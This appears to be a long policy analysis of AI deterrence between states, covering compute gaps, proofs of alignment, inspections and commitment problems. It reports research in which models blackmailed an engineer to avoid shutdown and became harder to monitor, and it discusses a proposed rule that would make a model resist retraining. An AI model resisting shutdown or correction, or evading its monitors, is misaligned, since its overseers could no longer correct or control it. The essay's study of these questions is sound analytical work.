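Mazarr doubts that there will be a moment of dominance, when one country could impose its will on everyone. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Some areas, such as biology and strategic decisions, involve so many interacting causes and so much chance that more intelligence will not bring proportionate gains. Even where AI makes real discoveries, people will need years to validate them and manufacture the results. He also expects developers to need new methods beyond today's large language models, which would make progress even more uneven.

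Fearon argues that even if AI produced a brilliant design for a swarm of drones, people would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of details and train an army to use it. Many of those people would disagree about the costs and benefits, and better AI would not remove their disagreements. Robots and automated factories might eventually reduce the number of people whose cooperation is needed.

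In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe take as a premise that no major power will reach an important milestone long before the others, and they support this with the progress of Chinese companies such as DeepSeek up to 2025. They add that a state with a temporary lead would be unsure how large its lead was or how long it would last, and so would hesitate to do anything dramatic with it.

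However, gradual progress does not guarantee equality. Britain industrialized over many decades, and by 1840 its steamships and guns could still defeat China with little difficulty. Gradual progress does give a rival time to notice that it is falling behind and respond. Mazarr's argument is therefore better evidence against a sudden coup than against eventual dominance.

Research could also speed up abruptly even if automation advances steadily. If AI does half of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes twice as fast. At 90 per cent it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Most of the acceleration comes at the end, when AI takes over the last human tasks. Real research would speed up less because experiments take time, but a sharp acceleration could still follow a long period of modest gains.

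### The gap in late 2026

China is much further behind in computing power than in the quality of its models. According to *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip that researchers use as a common unit. Epoch AI expects that to reach 141,000 by early 2028. Its *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) puts the site, one of China's largest, at about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

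The gap in chip production is wider. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to keep their processors supplied with data, and Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei can use in 2026. Epoch AI expects this gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese memory production grows, but Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory is likely to grow from nearly three times to nine by then. Together, these figures suggest that Huawei's total output of computing power would rise from roughly a two-hundredth of Nvidia's to about a hundredth. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. China has other sources of chips, so these figures overstate the gap between China and the United States.

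American and Chinese models are much closer. The best open models are Chinese, so how far they lag gives a rough idea of China's position. Open models are those whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, are openly available. Between January and May 2026, they trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's combined index of capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private results are probably more reliable, since developers can tune their models to public tests. The true gap may be even larger, because American companies have stronger models they have not released.

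A delay of four to ten months is small by the standards of military technology, and if progress continued at its present pace, it is hard to see how such a lead could bring dominance. China's shortage of chips could matter much more in a recursion, where a country's computing power would limit how many AI researchers it could run and how many experiments they could do. If the models were equally efficient, a project with 7 per cent of its rival's computing power could run only 700 copies for the rival's 10,000. China has kept close so far despite having fewer chips, but it may not be able to once AI does the research.

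Companies' reports differ on how near that point is. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. As Mazarr would expect, the results were uneven, with agents succeeding at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

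Google DeepMind was more sceptical. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But in an interview reported by The News International in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

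The reports conflict less than they appear to, because OpenAI counted finished tasks while Google DeepMind measured overall progress. If AI instantly did 46 per cent of all research work and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would be less than twice as fast. In practice the gain would be smaller, because tasks of two to four hours are only part of the work and somebody has to check the results. Neither company described a recursion, but OpenAI's figure doubled in seven months, which is a reason for a rival to watch closely.

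### When the rival is wrong

A government decides whether to sabotage a project based on whether it believes the project would bring dominance, and that belief may be wrong. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller, who also worked on the critique of MAIM led by Rehman, argues that stability depends less on the actual pace of AI than on what leaders expect from it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns in the same volume that a state could feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent.

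In the example at the start of this section, sabotaging a perfectly aligned project is worthwhile for a rival that puts b above 25 per cent. A government that put b at 30 per cent would therefore have reason to sabotage the project even if Fearon is right that the true chance is close to zero. A government could also make the opposite mistake and do nothing because it wrongly trusted its deterrent, which might leave it at another state's mercy.

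Mazarr expects that leaders on all sides will see that progress is gradual and uneven, and that this will calm them. Mueller has less faith in good information, observing that major wars often happen because clever, reasonably well-informed leaders make poor decisions. He cites Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. But he also thinks that successful deterrence is common and that leaders usually avoid risks they can recognize. Fear of losing a race would therefore not be enough to cause an attack unless leaders also believed that attacking was better than waiting.

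Experts would find it hard to correct a false belief about superintelligence, because the evidence needed to do so does not exist yet. Fearon's argument about testing also applies here. If nobody can test a disarming strike, neither the state that would use it nor the state that fears it can be sure whether it would work. This doubt discourages the leader from attacking, but it could encourage the rival to attempt sabotage.

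Mueller advises a country that is ahead not to oversell AGI's military potential to an already nervous rival. He concedes that the US government has little influence over expectations of AGI. Companies and their supporters shape those expectations much more, and promises of overwhelming power help them attract investors.

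## What proof of alignment would tell a rival

Suppose the leading state tries to calm a nervous rival by offering to prove that its system is aligned. The offer could refer to at least four different properties:

1. Containment: the system will not escape human control.
2. Obedience: it does what its government orders.
3. Refusal: it will not carry out certain acts, whoever orders them.
4. Durability: it will keep these properties after its developers retrain it.

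A system can have some of these without the others. An obedient system, for example, might refuse nothing at all.

A rival that accepted proof of containment would no longer have to fear that a foreign laboratory would lose control of its system by mistake and endanger the rival's people. But the rival would learn nothing about what the foreign government planned to do with the system.

Proof that a system reliably follows orders reduces the danger of losing control, because such a system is unlikely to turn on humanity by itself. But it increases the danger that a government will use the system against a rival. The rival learns that the system would try to find the rival's submarines or disable its command network if ordered to. Before the proof, the rival could hope that the system was too unreliable for such work, or that the other side's generals would not trust it.

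Refusal is the only one of the four properties that directly reduces the danger of domination. How much it helps depends on which acts the system refuses. A system that would never plan an invasion might still design better chips, run cheaper factories and improve missile defences, and those could be enough to make its owner dominant. A state also cannot prove both that its system will follow every order and that it will refuse some. It is also unclear whether a government would accept such limits on itself.

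Durability matters for both domination and loss of control, because without it the other proofs apply only to the version that was examined. The builder and the rival both want containment to last, but only the rival has a strong interest in making the refusals last, and the builder's engineers do the retraining. The rival would be most reassured by a system that even the builder's government could not change. But the European Union's code of practice counts the inability to reliably modify a model as a loss of control, so a safety researcher would see the strongest protection against domination as a danger in itself.

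### The four proofs in numbers

The threat formula treated the rival's expected loss under a controlled system, D, as a single number. Splitting it into three parts shows what each proof changes:

D = a × r × L

Here a is the chance that the government orders its system to subdue the rival, r is the chance that the system carries out the order successfully, and L is the rival's loss if it does. Suppose that a is 0.6 and L is 100 (all the numbers in this example are invented). Before seeing any proof, the rival puts r at 0.7 and q, the chance that the government loses control of the system, at 0.3. The rival would also lose 100 if control failed. As before, sabotage is worthwhile when the total threat, T, is above 40.

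| What the rival believes | q | r | D | T | Does sabotage pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proof | 0.3 | 0.7 | 42 | 59.4 | Yes |
| Containment | 0 | 0.7 | 42 | 42 | Yes |
| Containment and obedience | 0 | 1 | 60 | 60 | Yes |
| Containment and refusal | 0 | 0.2 | 12 | 12 | No |
| Containment and refusal, but a 70 per cent chance that retraining removes the refusals | 0 | 0.76 | 45.6 | 45.6 | Yes |

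Proving both containment and obedience leaves the threat slightly higher than it was before the rival saw any evidence. Refusal brings the threat well below the threshold, but only if the rival expects the refusals to last. In the final row, r is 1 if the builder removes the refusals and 0.2 if it does not, for a weighted average of 0.76.

None of the proofs changes *a*, because *a* depends on the government that controls the machine, not the machine. Proof of containment would therefore be enough only for a government that already thought *a* was low, such as the friendly ally in the earlier table.

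### Loyalty to the principal

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a standard of conduct for AI agents that borrows from the law and has three duties. An agent owes the public reasonable care, which means taking the precautions a reasonable person would take against harms that tort or criminal law covers. It must not say anything it knows to be false, though it may decline to answer. It also owes its principal the loyalty of a fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, so it must put the principal's interests first, serve no conflicting interest and keep the principal reasonably informed.

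This standard is meant for AI assistants and agents in the economy, where it seems sensible, and is not offered as a way to reassure foreign governments. But it is the closest the paper comes to defining a well-behaved AI, so the question here is how a rival would see a superintelligence that met it perfectly.

Suppose the government tells such a system to design a missile shield, one of the superweapons that Hendrycks and colleagues fear. The system can do so without lying or breaking the law, and loyalty requires it to do the work well. Its duty to keep the government informed could worry the rival as much as the shield, because the system would have to report any weakness it noticed in the rival's nuclear forces.

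The duty of care gives the rival some protection, since an unprovoked attack would harm many people. But states authorize their armed forces to do things that would be crimes for anyone else, and the government that owns the system can also change its country's laws, so a rival would be unwise to depend on that duty.

Honesty might help more, because a system that never lied would be poorly suited to running elaborate deceptions that could confuse a rival in a crisis, and foreign inspectors could question it directly. But it could still withhold answers, and its loyalty would often require it to. The inspectors would also need separate evidence of its honesty before they could believe its answers.

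Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using a citizens' assembly to guide an AI's values, as distinct from its legal duties. American systems would learn from the preferences an assembly of Americans had voted for. The assembly would represent more people than a company's staff does, but nobody in China would have a vote. Its members might care about foreigners' welfare and still want the United States to stay ahead of China.

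In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts discussing a model spec, a statement of how the developer wants its AI to behave, before giving them the usual alignment training. Two models could receive identical alignment training and still adopt different values because they had learned about different specs. An outsider who heard that a model had been trained with a respected alignment procedure would therefore also need to know which spec it had learned about.

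### Watching activities instead of alignment

MAIM's main example of a red line is an activity, an intelligence recursion, and it does not require states to measure their rivals' alignment. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation by themselves, "disruption would clearly be warranted". They make no exception for well-aligned AIs. A project that started a recursion would therefore become a target even if it had excellent evidence of alignment.

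Hendrycks and colleagues also single out three capabilities as warning signs: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. These signs concern what a system can do, and an obedient system can have all three capabilities.

"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, describes an intelligence recursion that states might one day accept. It would be slow, several countries would supervise it, the participants would tolerate very little risk, and they would negotiate how to share the benefits. Evidence of alignment would help to show that the risk was low. It would not show who was supervising the work or who would benefit, so a safe system alone would not meet the paper's conditions.

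A red line based on an activity is practical because a rival may be able to learn whether people are still directing a laboratory's research, even if it cannot tell what the laboratory's models would do in a war. It also does not require the two governments to agree on a theory of alignment. But a builder that has crossed the line gets little credit for careful work. Hendrycks and Khoja would probably answer that the builder can earn credit earlier by choosing a less risky method, which is what they want the threat to encourage.

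Inspections would serve much the same purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding military deployments. Inspectors would distinguish data centres that only serve consumers from those that threaten the balance of power. The proposal includes AI inspectors that could read code and commands on site and perhaps disclose only "whether the facility is creating new destabilizing models".

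States could agree to count misalignment as destabilizing, and an AI inspector could then test for it. But a model that passed might still be destabilizing because one government would control it. The inspector's own alignment would also be a problem, since both governments would have to believe it was loyal to neither of them. That may be as hard to prove as anything the inspector was meant to check.

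### Whether the red lines would work

David Abecassis examines MAIM as a form of deterrence in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He sets out seven conditions for success, in which the "deterrer" makes the threat and the "deterred" is the state it hopes to restrain:

1. The deterred state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterrer can monitor the red line.
3. The deterrer can communicate it clearly.
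4. The deterrer is believably capable of carrying out its threat.
5. It is believably willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs the net gain from the action.
7. The deterred state responds sufficiently to costs and benefits.

Alignment is not on the list, but solving it makes the sixth condition harder to meet. Suppose a builder values a controlled superintelligence at 100 and a loss of control at −100. If q, the chance of losing control, is 0.3, the finished project is worth 70 − 30, or 40. A rival threatens sabotage that has an even chance of stopping the project and would do 25 in other damage whether or not it succeeds. The builder can then expect 20 − 25, or −5, from going ahead, so it has reason to hold back. If it solves alignment and q falls to 0, it can expect 50 − 25, or 25, and the same threat no longer deters it.

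Abecassis criticizes the red lines most. A recursion comes so late that a rival would have little time between noticing it and facing a decisive weapon. A state could also approach it in many small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. AI abilities advance together, so a model meant for ordinary programming may also be better at AI research. Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and further training or new software tools can make a finished model more capable. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

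He also objects that the plan for inspections is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state can threaten to punish a violation only if it can detect one, and it may need inspections to do that. MIRI's analysis suggests that a state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, though this would resemble blackmail, and the state would have to examine any openness it won this way extremely carefully.

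Jason Ross Arnold raises a related objection in his essay for AI Frontiers. He identifies four obstacles to watching a rival:

- Chips, computing power and data centres are incomplete signs of progress, because a better algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data can matter as much.
- A breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can detect it and respond.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, may share the work.
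- Spying to monitor a project is hard to distinguish from spying to copy it, so observation can itself increase tension.

A government with poor information could raise a false alarm or miss a real threat. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage what it believes is a bid for superintelligence, but China is building a national cloud computing service. The United States could also miss a powerful new design until China has superintelligence. Arnold cites DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025, as a sign that agencies can overlook this kind of progress.

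Arnold's objection applies more strongly to alignment. A state can count some of a rival's chips, and a better algorithm eventually improves a model's performance. But an aligned system and a misaligned one could use the same chips, electricity and research staff. Even a spy agency that perfectly measured every sign on both of Arnold's lists could not tell the two systems apart from those signs.

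Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need exact red lines set in advance. The United States has not specified how destructive a cyberattack must be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has used one to take down the American power grid. Courts likewise enforce laws that require people to behave "reasonably". A threshold of "AGI" would be too vague, but states could begin with a rough line and clarify it through talks.

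They also see a way for states to start despite the circularity that Abecassis describes. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology and need little further reason to spy on AI. States could therefore begin with the intelligence they can gather and the threats they can make on their own, and move towards inspections later. If a red line at recursion proved too late, the same inspections could support an earlier one with a wider margin of safety.

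This is a good answer to the claim that MAIM cannot get started. It is less help to a state hoping to prove that its system is aligned, because espionage is best at finding out what a laboratory is doing and how far it has got. An earlier red line could leave even less room for such proof. Abecassis prefers one based on advanced chip manufacturing or large concentrations of computing power, and a rival would then object before there was a system to examine.

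### What developers could show in 2026

A builder that wanted to reassure a rival would first have to convince its own staff that its system was aligned. In 2026, developers could measure and reduce some kinds of bad behaviour, but they could not show that a frontier model was aligned in general.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before their release. Its researchers write in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, and that "alignment is not solved". Developers therefore rely on oversight, often by having one AI review another's actions and written reasoning. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make this oversight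 possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

A day later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic described the same concern in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic's latest model is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has shifted towards work with nearer-term uses in safety. One aim is to inspect a model's internal activity directly, since its written reasoning may reveal less than it used to.

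Good test results can also mislead. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied older Claude models that sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training the models on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in similar dilemmas cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding better explanations of why the conduct was right cut it to about 3 per cent, but training so close to the test did not improve the models' results on separate audits. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

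When the researchers trained a model more broadly, to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas of their own, it improved just as much on the test with about one twenty-eighth of the data and did better on a wider assessment. These results are encouraging, but they are for particular models and tests. In December, Lindsey still wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

Evidence on whether alignment survives further training is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in closely related situations, but that the effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. On more realistic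 tests, it made little difference whether the documents portrayed good or bad behaviour. The two companies used different models and materials, so the results do not contradict each other, but they give a rival no general reason to expect that a property will survive retraining.

Anthropic acknowledged in August that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging", even though researchers have tests for common failures such as deception and flattery. Even if a model scored perfectly on those tests, a rival would not know how the government controlling it intended to use it.

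### What a foreign inspector would face

A foreign government would have all of these difficulties and would also distrust the builder. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes three parts of oversight: auditing a model before its release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A rival might negotiate an audit, but it is hard to imagine the Pentagon letting Chinese officials monitor a model at work on military planning or investigate its mistakes.

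Even the audit would probably be limited. The methods Lindsey describes require access to a model's inner workings, which are also what a spy would most want to steal. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue more broadly that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so checking compliance with an agreement would mean intruding on both military and economic secrets. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control.

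Inspectors would also need to know that they were examining the right model. A builder could show them a system that firmly refuses harmful requests and keep another for its armed forces. A convincing inspection might prevent sabotage, so the builder would have a motive to deceive them. Arnold expects states in this position to hide their progress and spread false information about it, and a state could mislead its rival about alignment for the same reason. Public statements would not settle the matter either. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies might deter thieves by announcing that their models contain hidden flaws, but add that this could be a bluff.

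These doubts can quickly weaken good evidence. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the builder's military model has firm refusals, and that a model with firm refusals would pass an inspection 95 per cent of the time. Inspectors with full access would wrongly pass a model without them 20 per cent of the time. A pass then raises the rival's confidence from 50 per cent to about 83 per cent (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.20)). If restricted access raises the rate of wrong passes to 60 per cent, a pass raises the rival's confidence to only about 61 per cent. Now suppose there is also a 50 per cent chance that a builder whose model lacks firm refusals would substitute another model that is certain to pass. That builder would then pass 80 per cent of the time, and a pass would raise the rival's confidence to only about 54 per cent, 4 percentage points higher than before the inspection.

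Retraining adds a further problem. Developers often retrain models for innocent reasons, such as correcting mistakes, adding abilities or adapting to new tasks, so a rival could not treat every change as a betrayal. It could ask to inspect each new version, which might be practical if one appeared twice a year, but probably not at the pace of a recursion. Monitoring methods may not be ready either. According to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), many are new and researchers poorly understand their limits.

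Better access would remove some of these doubts. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists transparency among the ways a leading state could reassure a rival and make an attack less attractive. Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume that uncertainty about rivals causes more instability than AGI itself, and that a faster and more open race could be safer. Such openness could correct a rival's exaggerated fears, but it could also confirm that the rival was right to be afraid, if its inspectors found an obedient system well ahead of anything their own country had.

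Complete access would also let inspectors study the model's inner workings, test it without limits and follow every change, which would teach them much of what they needed to build one like it. The rival would then have less reason to fear domination, but mainly because the builder had given away part of its lead.

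## Whether the leading state could bind itself or share control

A rival that fears domination wants to know what the leading government will do once it has a superintelligence. That government may sincerely promise to leave other countries alone, but by then nobody else would be strong enough to enforce the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem: a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength.

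### The commitment problem

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the standard account of why states fight. War is costly, so there is nearly always some settlement that both sides would prefer. States may miss it because they misjudge each other and have reasons to bluff. They may also fight even when both know what the settlement would be, because one side could not trust the other to keep it.

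Fearon's model has endless periods and gives less weight to later ones, but a simplified version has two periods, with a prize worth 1 in each. In the first period the leader has a 0.3 chance of winning a war, and the winner would take both prizes. A rival that fights at once can expect 0.7 of each prize, or 1.4 in all, minus its losses from fighting.

By the second period the leader is certain to win a war, so it can take the whole second prize without fighting. The most it can offer the rival for peace is the whole first prize, worth 1. The rival is better off fighting if the damage it would suffer from war is less than 0.4. But if the leader's chance of winning rises only to 0.5, the rival can still bargain for half of the second prize. Peace is then worth up to 1.5 to the rival, and it has no reason to fight.

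| Leader's later chance of winning | Most the rival can get from peace | Value of fighting now | When the rival fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 minus the cost | If the cost is below 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 minus the cost | If the cost is below 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 minus the cost | Never |

The rival in this model fights because, in Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later. It need not expect an attack, and neither state misjudges the other's motives or enjoys conquest. The leader's good intentions therefore do not solve the problem by themselves.

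Fearon's main historical example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for peace, but the promise would have been so clearly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon thinks this fear probably made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but he does not claim that it caused the First World War by itself.

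*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the model to superintelligence. Countries usually punish a state that breaks a treaty by trading and cooperating with it less, but this would matter little to a state that already dominated them. The essay adds that rivals might welcome a superintelligence if its owner could somehow guarantee to share the wealth and leave them alone.

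In the example, alignment affects the leader's later chance of winning. That chance is more likely to reach 1 if the government can rely on its system than if it has to keep the system locked up. Solving alignment could therefore make the commitment problem worse.

The example also shows how much a binding promise would have to offer. If the leader could guarantee the rival 0.4 of the second prize, the rival would have no reason to fight, even if war cost it nothing. If the leader promised half and war would cost the rival 0.1, the rival would have no reason to fight as long as it thought the promise at least 60 per cent likely to hold.

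### Pledges and sacrifices

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) want the United States to convince adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if it had AI that made threatening them easy. They ask whether it could do so and identify two obstacles, which they call power shift and type shift.

Evidence from today may not apply to a state that has become much stronger. A country's good behaviour while others can punish it is weak evidence of how it would behave when they cannot. A fixed penalty would also shrink relative to a growing economy. If AI multiplied a country's output tenfold, a fine worth 5 per cent of its annual output today would be worth only 0.5 per cent.

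The LessWrong essay suggests that better lie detection might show whether leaders intend to keep the treaties they sign. But even a perfect lie detector would show only what the people it tested intended that day. A government's aims may change later, especially once dominance is within reach, which is known as type shift.

A public pledge works by making it embarrassing to break one's word. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it. Foreign governments would want to punish the breach but might no longer be able to. The state would still have some reason to keep its word, because a state that could flourish by trade and invention might not want to rule as a tyrant, but Patell and Guest think this reason is probably too weak to make a pledge believable.

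Making a large sacrifice does not work well either. Suppose avoiding an attack is worth 100 to a government that secretly plans to dominate others and 40 to one with no such plan. A sacrifice of 50 would then be worthwhile only for the government with the plan. Patell and Guest conclude that an aggressive state would always be willing to make such sacrifices and bide its time.

They see more promise in costs that a state can recover by behaving well. The United States could place valuable assets in escrow and get them back only if it kept its commitment. This does not depend on voters or on its reputation. But the assets would have to be worth more than domination, and somebody would have to keep them where a dominant state could not seize them.

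Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure what will happen. If the rival in the example sees an even chance that the leader's strength will rise to 1 or stay at 0.3, peace is worth up to 1.35 to it. It then fights only if war would do it less than 0.05 in damage. When the decision is that close, a modest pledge could persuade the rival not to fight. Pledges may therefore work while superintelligence is still doubtful but stop working as it becomes likely.

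### Denial, punishment and reassurance

A leading state that cannot make credible promises can still try to prevent an attack in other ways. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller divides the options into three. Denial makes an attack look unlikely to succeed. Punishment makes its consequences look too severe. Reassurance makes leaving the project alone look better than attacking it.

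In the threat formula, denial lowers s, the chance that sabotage succeeds, and punishment raises C, the cost of sabotage. Only reassurance lowers D, the rival's expected loss if the leader keeps control of its system.

A government can combine the approaches, but some of them conflict. For example, protecting a data centre from attack helps with denial, but rivals may be more reassured if they can attack it easily. Mueller also warns that reputations change slowly, because foreigners notice whatever fits their existing suspicions. Holding back on AGI may therefore not earn much trust, although racing hard for it makes reassurance more difficult.

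Leaving the project exposed is an unusual form of reassurance because the rival does not have to believe any promise. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each remained open to retaliation. Russia could still retaliate after the United States left the treaty in 2002, because missile defence remained very difficult. Mueller attributes nuclear vulnerability far more to physics than to any American wish to remain open to attack.

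AI projects may not stay vulnerable in the same way. Burying data centres takes years, which would give a rival some warning that the leader was changing its mind. But a superintelligence might find quicker defences, and the leader would be most tempted to use them when its system was nearly ready. Mueller also notes that the American AI industry is large, has many duplicate parts and is mostly privately owned, so deliberately making it vulnerable enough would be hard.

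Frelinger and Mueller rely mainly on denial. Their Rideout strategy calls for a more resilient AI industry and ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. It aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it. A state can do all this alone, so the strategy doesn't depend on anyone keeping an agreement.

The strategy would do more to ease the commitment problem if the weaker rival adopted it. If the rival could withstand AI-enabled attacks, the leader would be less likely to win a later war, so the rival would have less reason to fight now. If the leader adopted the strategy, the effect would depend on what the leader built. Spare power supplies and better cybersecurity would threaten nobody, but a missile defence that countered the rival's forces would look much like the superweapon the rival feared.

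Mazarr combines all three approaches in what he calls Resilient Equilibrium. Its four parts are a mutual promise not to pre-empt the other's AI progress, better intelligence about AI programmes, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and resilience across society, which he considers the most important. He also wants each country to keep a reliable ability to retaliate by many different means, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

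The promise not to pre-empt restrains the weaker state more than the stronger one. A rival that kept it would give up its best means of pressure while the leader's power was growing, and would get no limit in return on what the leader did afterwards. However, Mazarr wants the United States to use each new capability with restraint, which would give rivals some evidence of its intentions as its power grew.

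Keeping pace with its rival and being able to retaliate would do more to protect the weaker state if the promises failed. If no country ever gains an overwhelming lead, as Mazarr expects, a state would gain little by breaking its promises late. But if one did pull far ahead, the promises would not protect the weaker state, which would have to depend on its defences.

### A rule written into the model

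Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (2025), thinks little a country says before becoming dominant would bind it afterwards. One possible exception is a promise built into the AI. The model's specification would forbid it to help overthrow other countries' governments and require it to obstruct any successor model without the same rule. Delaney doubts that the US government would accept such a tight constraint.

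Patell and Guest make a similar proposal. The United States has already pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty, for example in the UN Charter, and developers could train American AI systems to act on that principle. Most commitments bind a government by making it worse off if it breaks them, but this one would work by denying the government the AI help it needed to break it.

The strength of such a rule depends on who can rewrite it. A developer can change a specification and retrain the model, and a government could order the developer to do so in secret. Congress could make changes harder by requiring a public vote, but a later Congress could repeal the requirement. Patell and Guest add that anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests.

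Delaney's clause about successors is meant to solve this by having the system itself resist changes. It would still fail if engineers could build the next model without the current one's help, perhaps by using an older copy that lacked the rule. If it worked, it might also prevent engineers from correcting the system's mistakes. Patell and Guest also warn that whoever can lock in respect for sovereignty could use the same technique to lock in something malicious.

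A rival would also need to confirm that there was no secret American system without the rule, which could mean tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the United States.

A specification would also be hard to word. A rule against direct help with overthrowing a government would leave indirect routes to dominance open, while a rule against everything that might contribute to dominance would prevent much useful science. A specification therefore seems more valuable as evidence of a government's present intentions than as a guarantee.

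The two governments could agree that neither may change the rule without the other's consent. That agreement would be harder to reverse in secret, but the leading state would then be sharing control with its rival rather than restraining itself.

### Keeping rivals level

*The Rival AI Deployment Problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a state that learns a competitor is about to deploy advanced AI. The state can accept the deployment, threaten force, or seek a prior agreement on safety tests and permitted uses. The essay concedes that any such agreement faces the commitment problem. Arrangements that change who holds the advantage try to avoid this problem by relying less on the stronger state's promises about how it will use that advantage.

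The simplest way for the leading state to limit itself is to keep the capability gap small. Fearon notes that a rising state may have good reason to give away or limit its new strength, because doing so may avert an attack. European powers did something similar when they allowed rivals "compensation", usually territory, after one of them made a gain.

The example shows why a leader might agree. Suppose war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.2. The rival can then expect 1.2 from fighting and the leader 0.4. If the leader shares enough technology to hold its later chance of winning at 0.5, the two can split the second prize equally, and the rival will accept peace for 0.7 of the first. The leader keeps 0.8 in total, twice what it could expect from war. But if the leader thinks the rival would never attack, it does better to share nothing and take the whole second prize. A leader therefore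 has reason to accept parity only if it takes the threat of sabotage seriously.

Sharing works best in small steps. Fearon's discussion of territory suggests why. If states can adjust the balance by trading land a little at a time, they should be able to avoid war, but a single transfer that sharply changes the odds of winning a war can make a deal impossible. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. States could share access to chips or models gradually, but an intelligence recursion might change the odds all at once.

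Parity alone would not prevent a late dash for the lead. Countries often cooperate because they expect to deal with each other again and can answer one betrayal with another. Fearon compares states facing a possible knockout blow to two gunslingers, who cannot rely on the threat of retaliation because the victim of the first betrayal would be dead. Two states at parity would need early warning of a secret recursion and a way to stop it.

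### A shared means of stopping

Hendrycks and colleagues briefly propose joint off-switches as the cooperative counterpart of sabotage, just as verification is the cooperative counterpart of espionage. They do not explain how such a switch would work, but they suggest elsewhere that AI chips could stop running unless an outside authority keeps renewing their permission to run. A group of governments could share that authority.

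Such a switch would address the commitment problem directly. In Fearon's model, the weaker state fights early partly because it cannot commit itself to fight later, when its chances are worse. If it could, it would keep its bargaining power and could wait. A government with a working switch could likewise let the leader's project continue and stop it only if it became threatening, with much less risk of starting a war.

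The states would have to decide how many of them must agree to a shutdown. If all must agree, the leader can veto a shutdown, so the switch does not protect the other states from the leader. If any state can order a shutdown alone, the work may stop often. If five states could each do so, and each had a 5 per cent chance in a given year of stopping the project by mistake or to extract concessions, the chance of at least one such stoppage that year would be 23 per cent.

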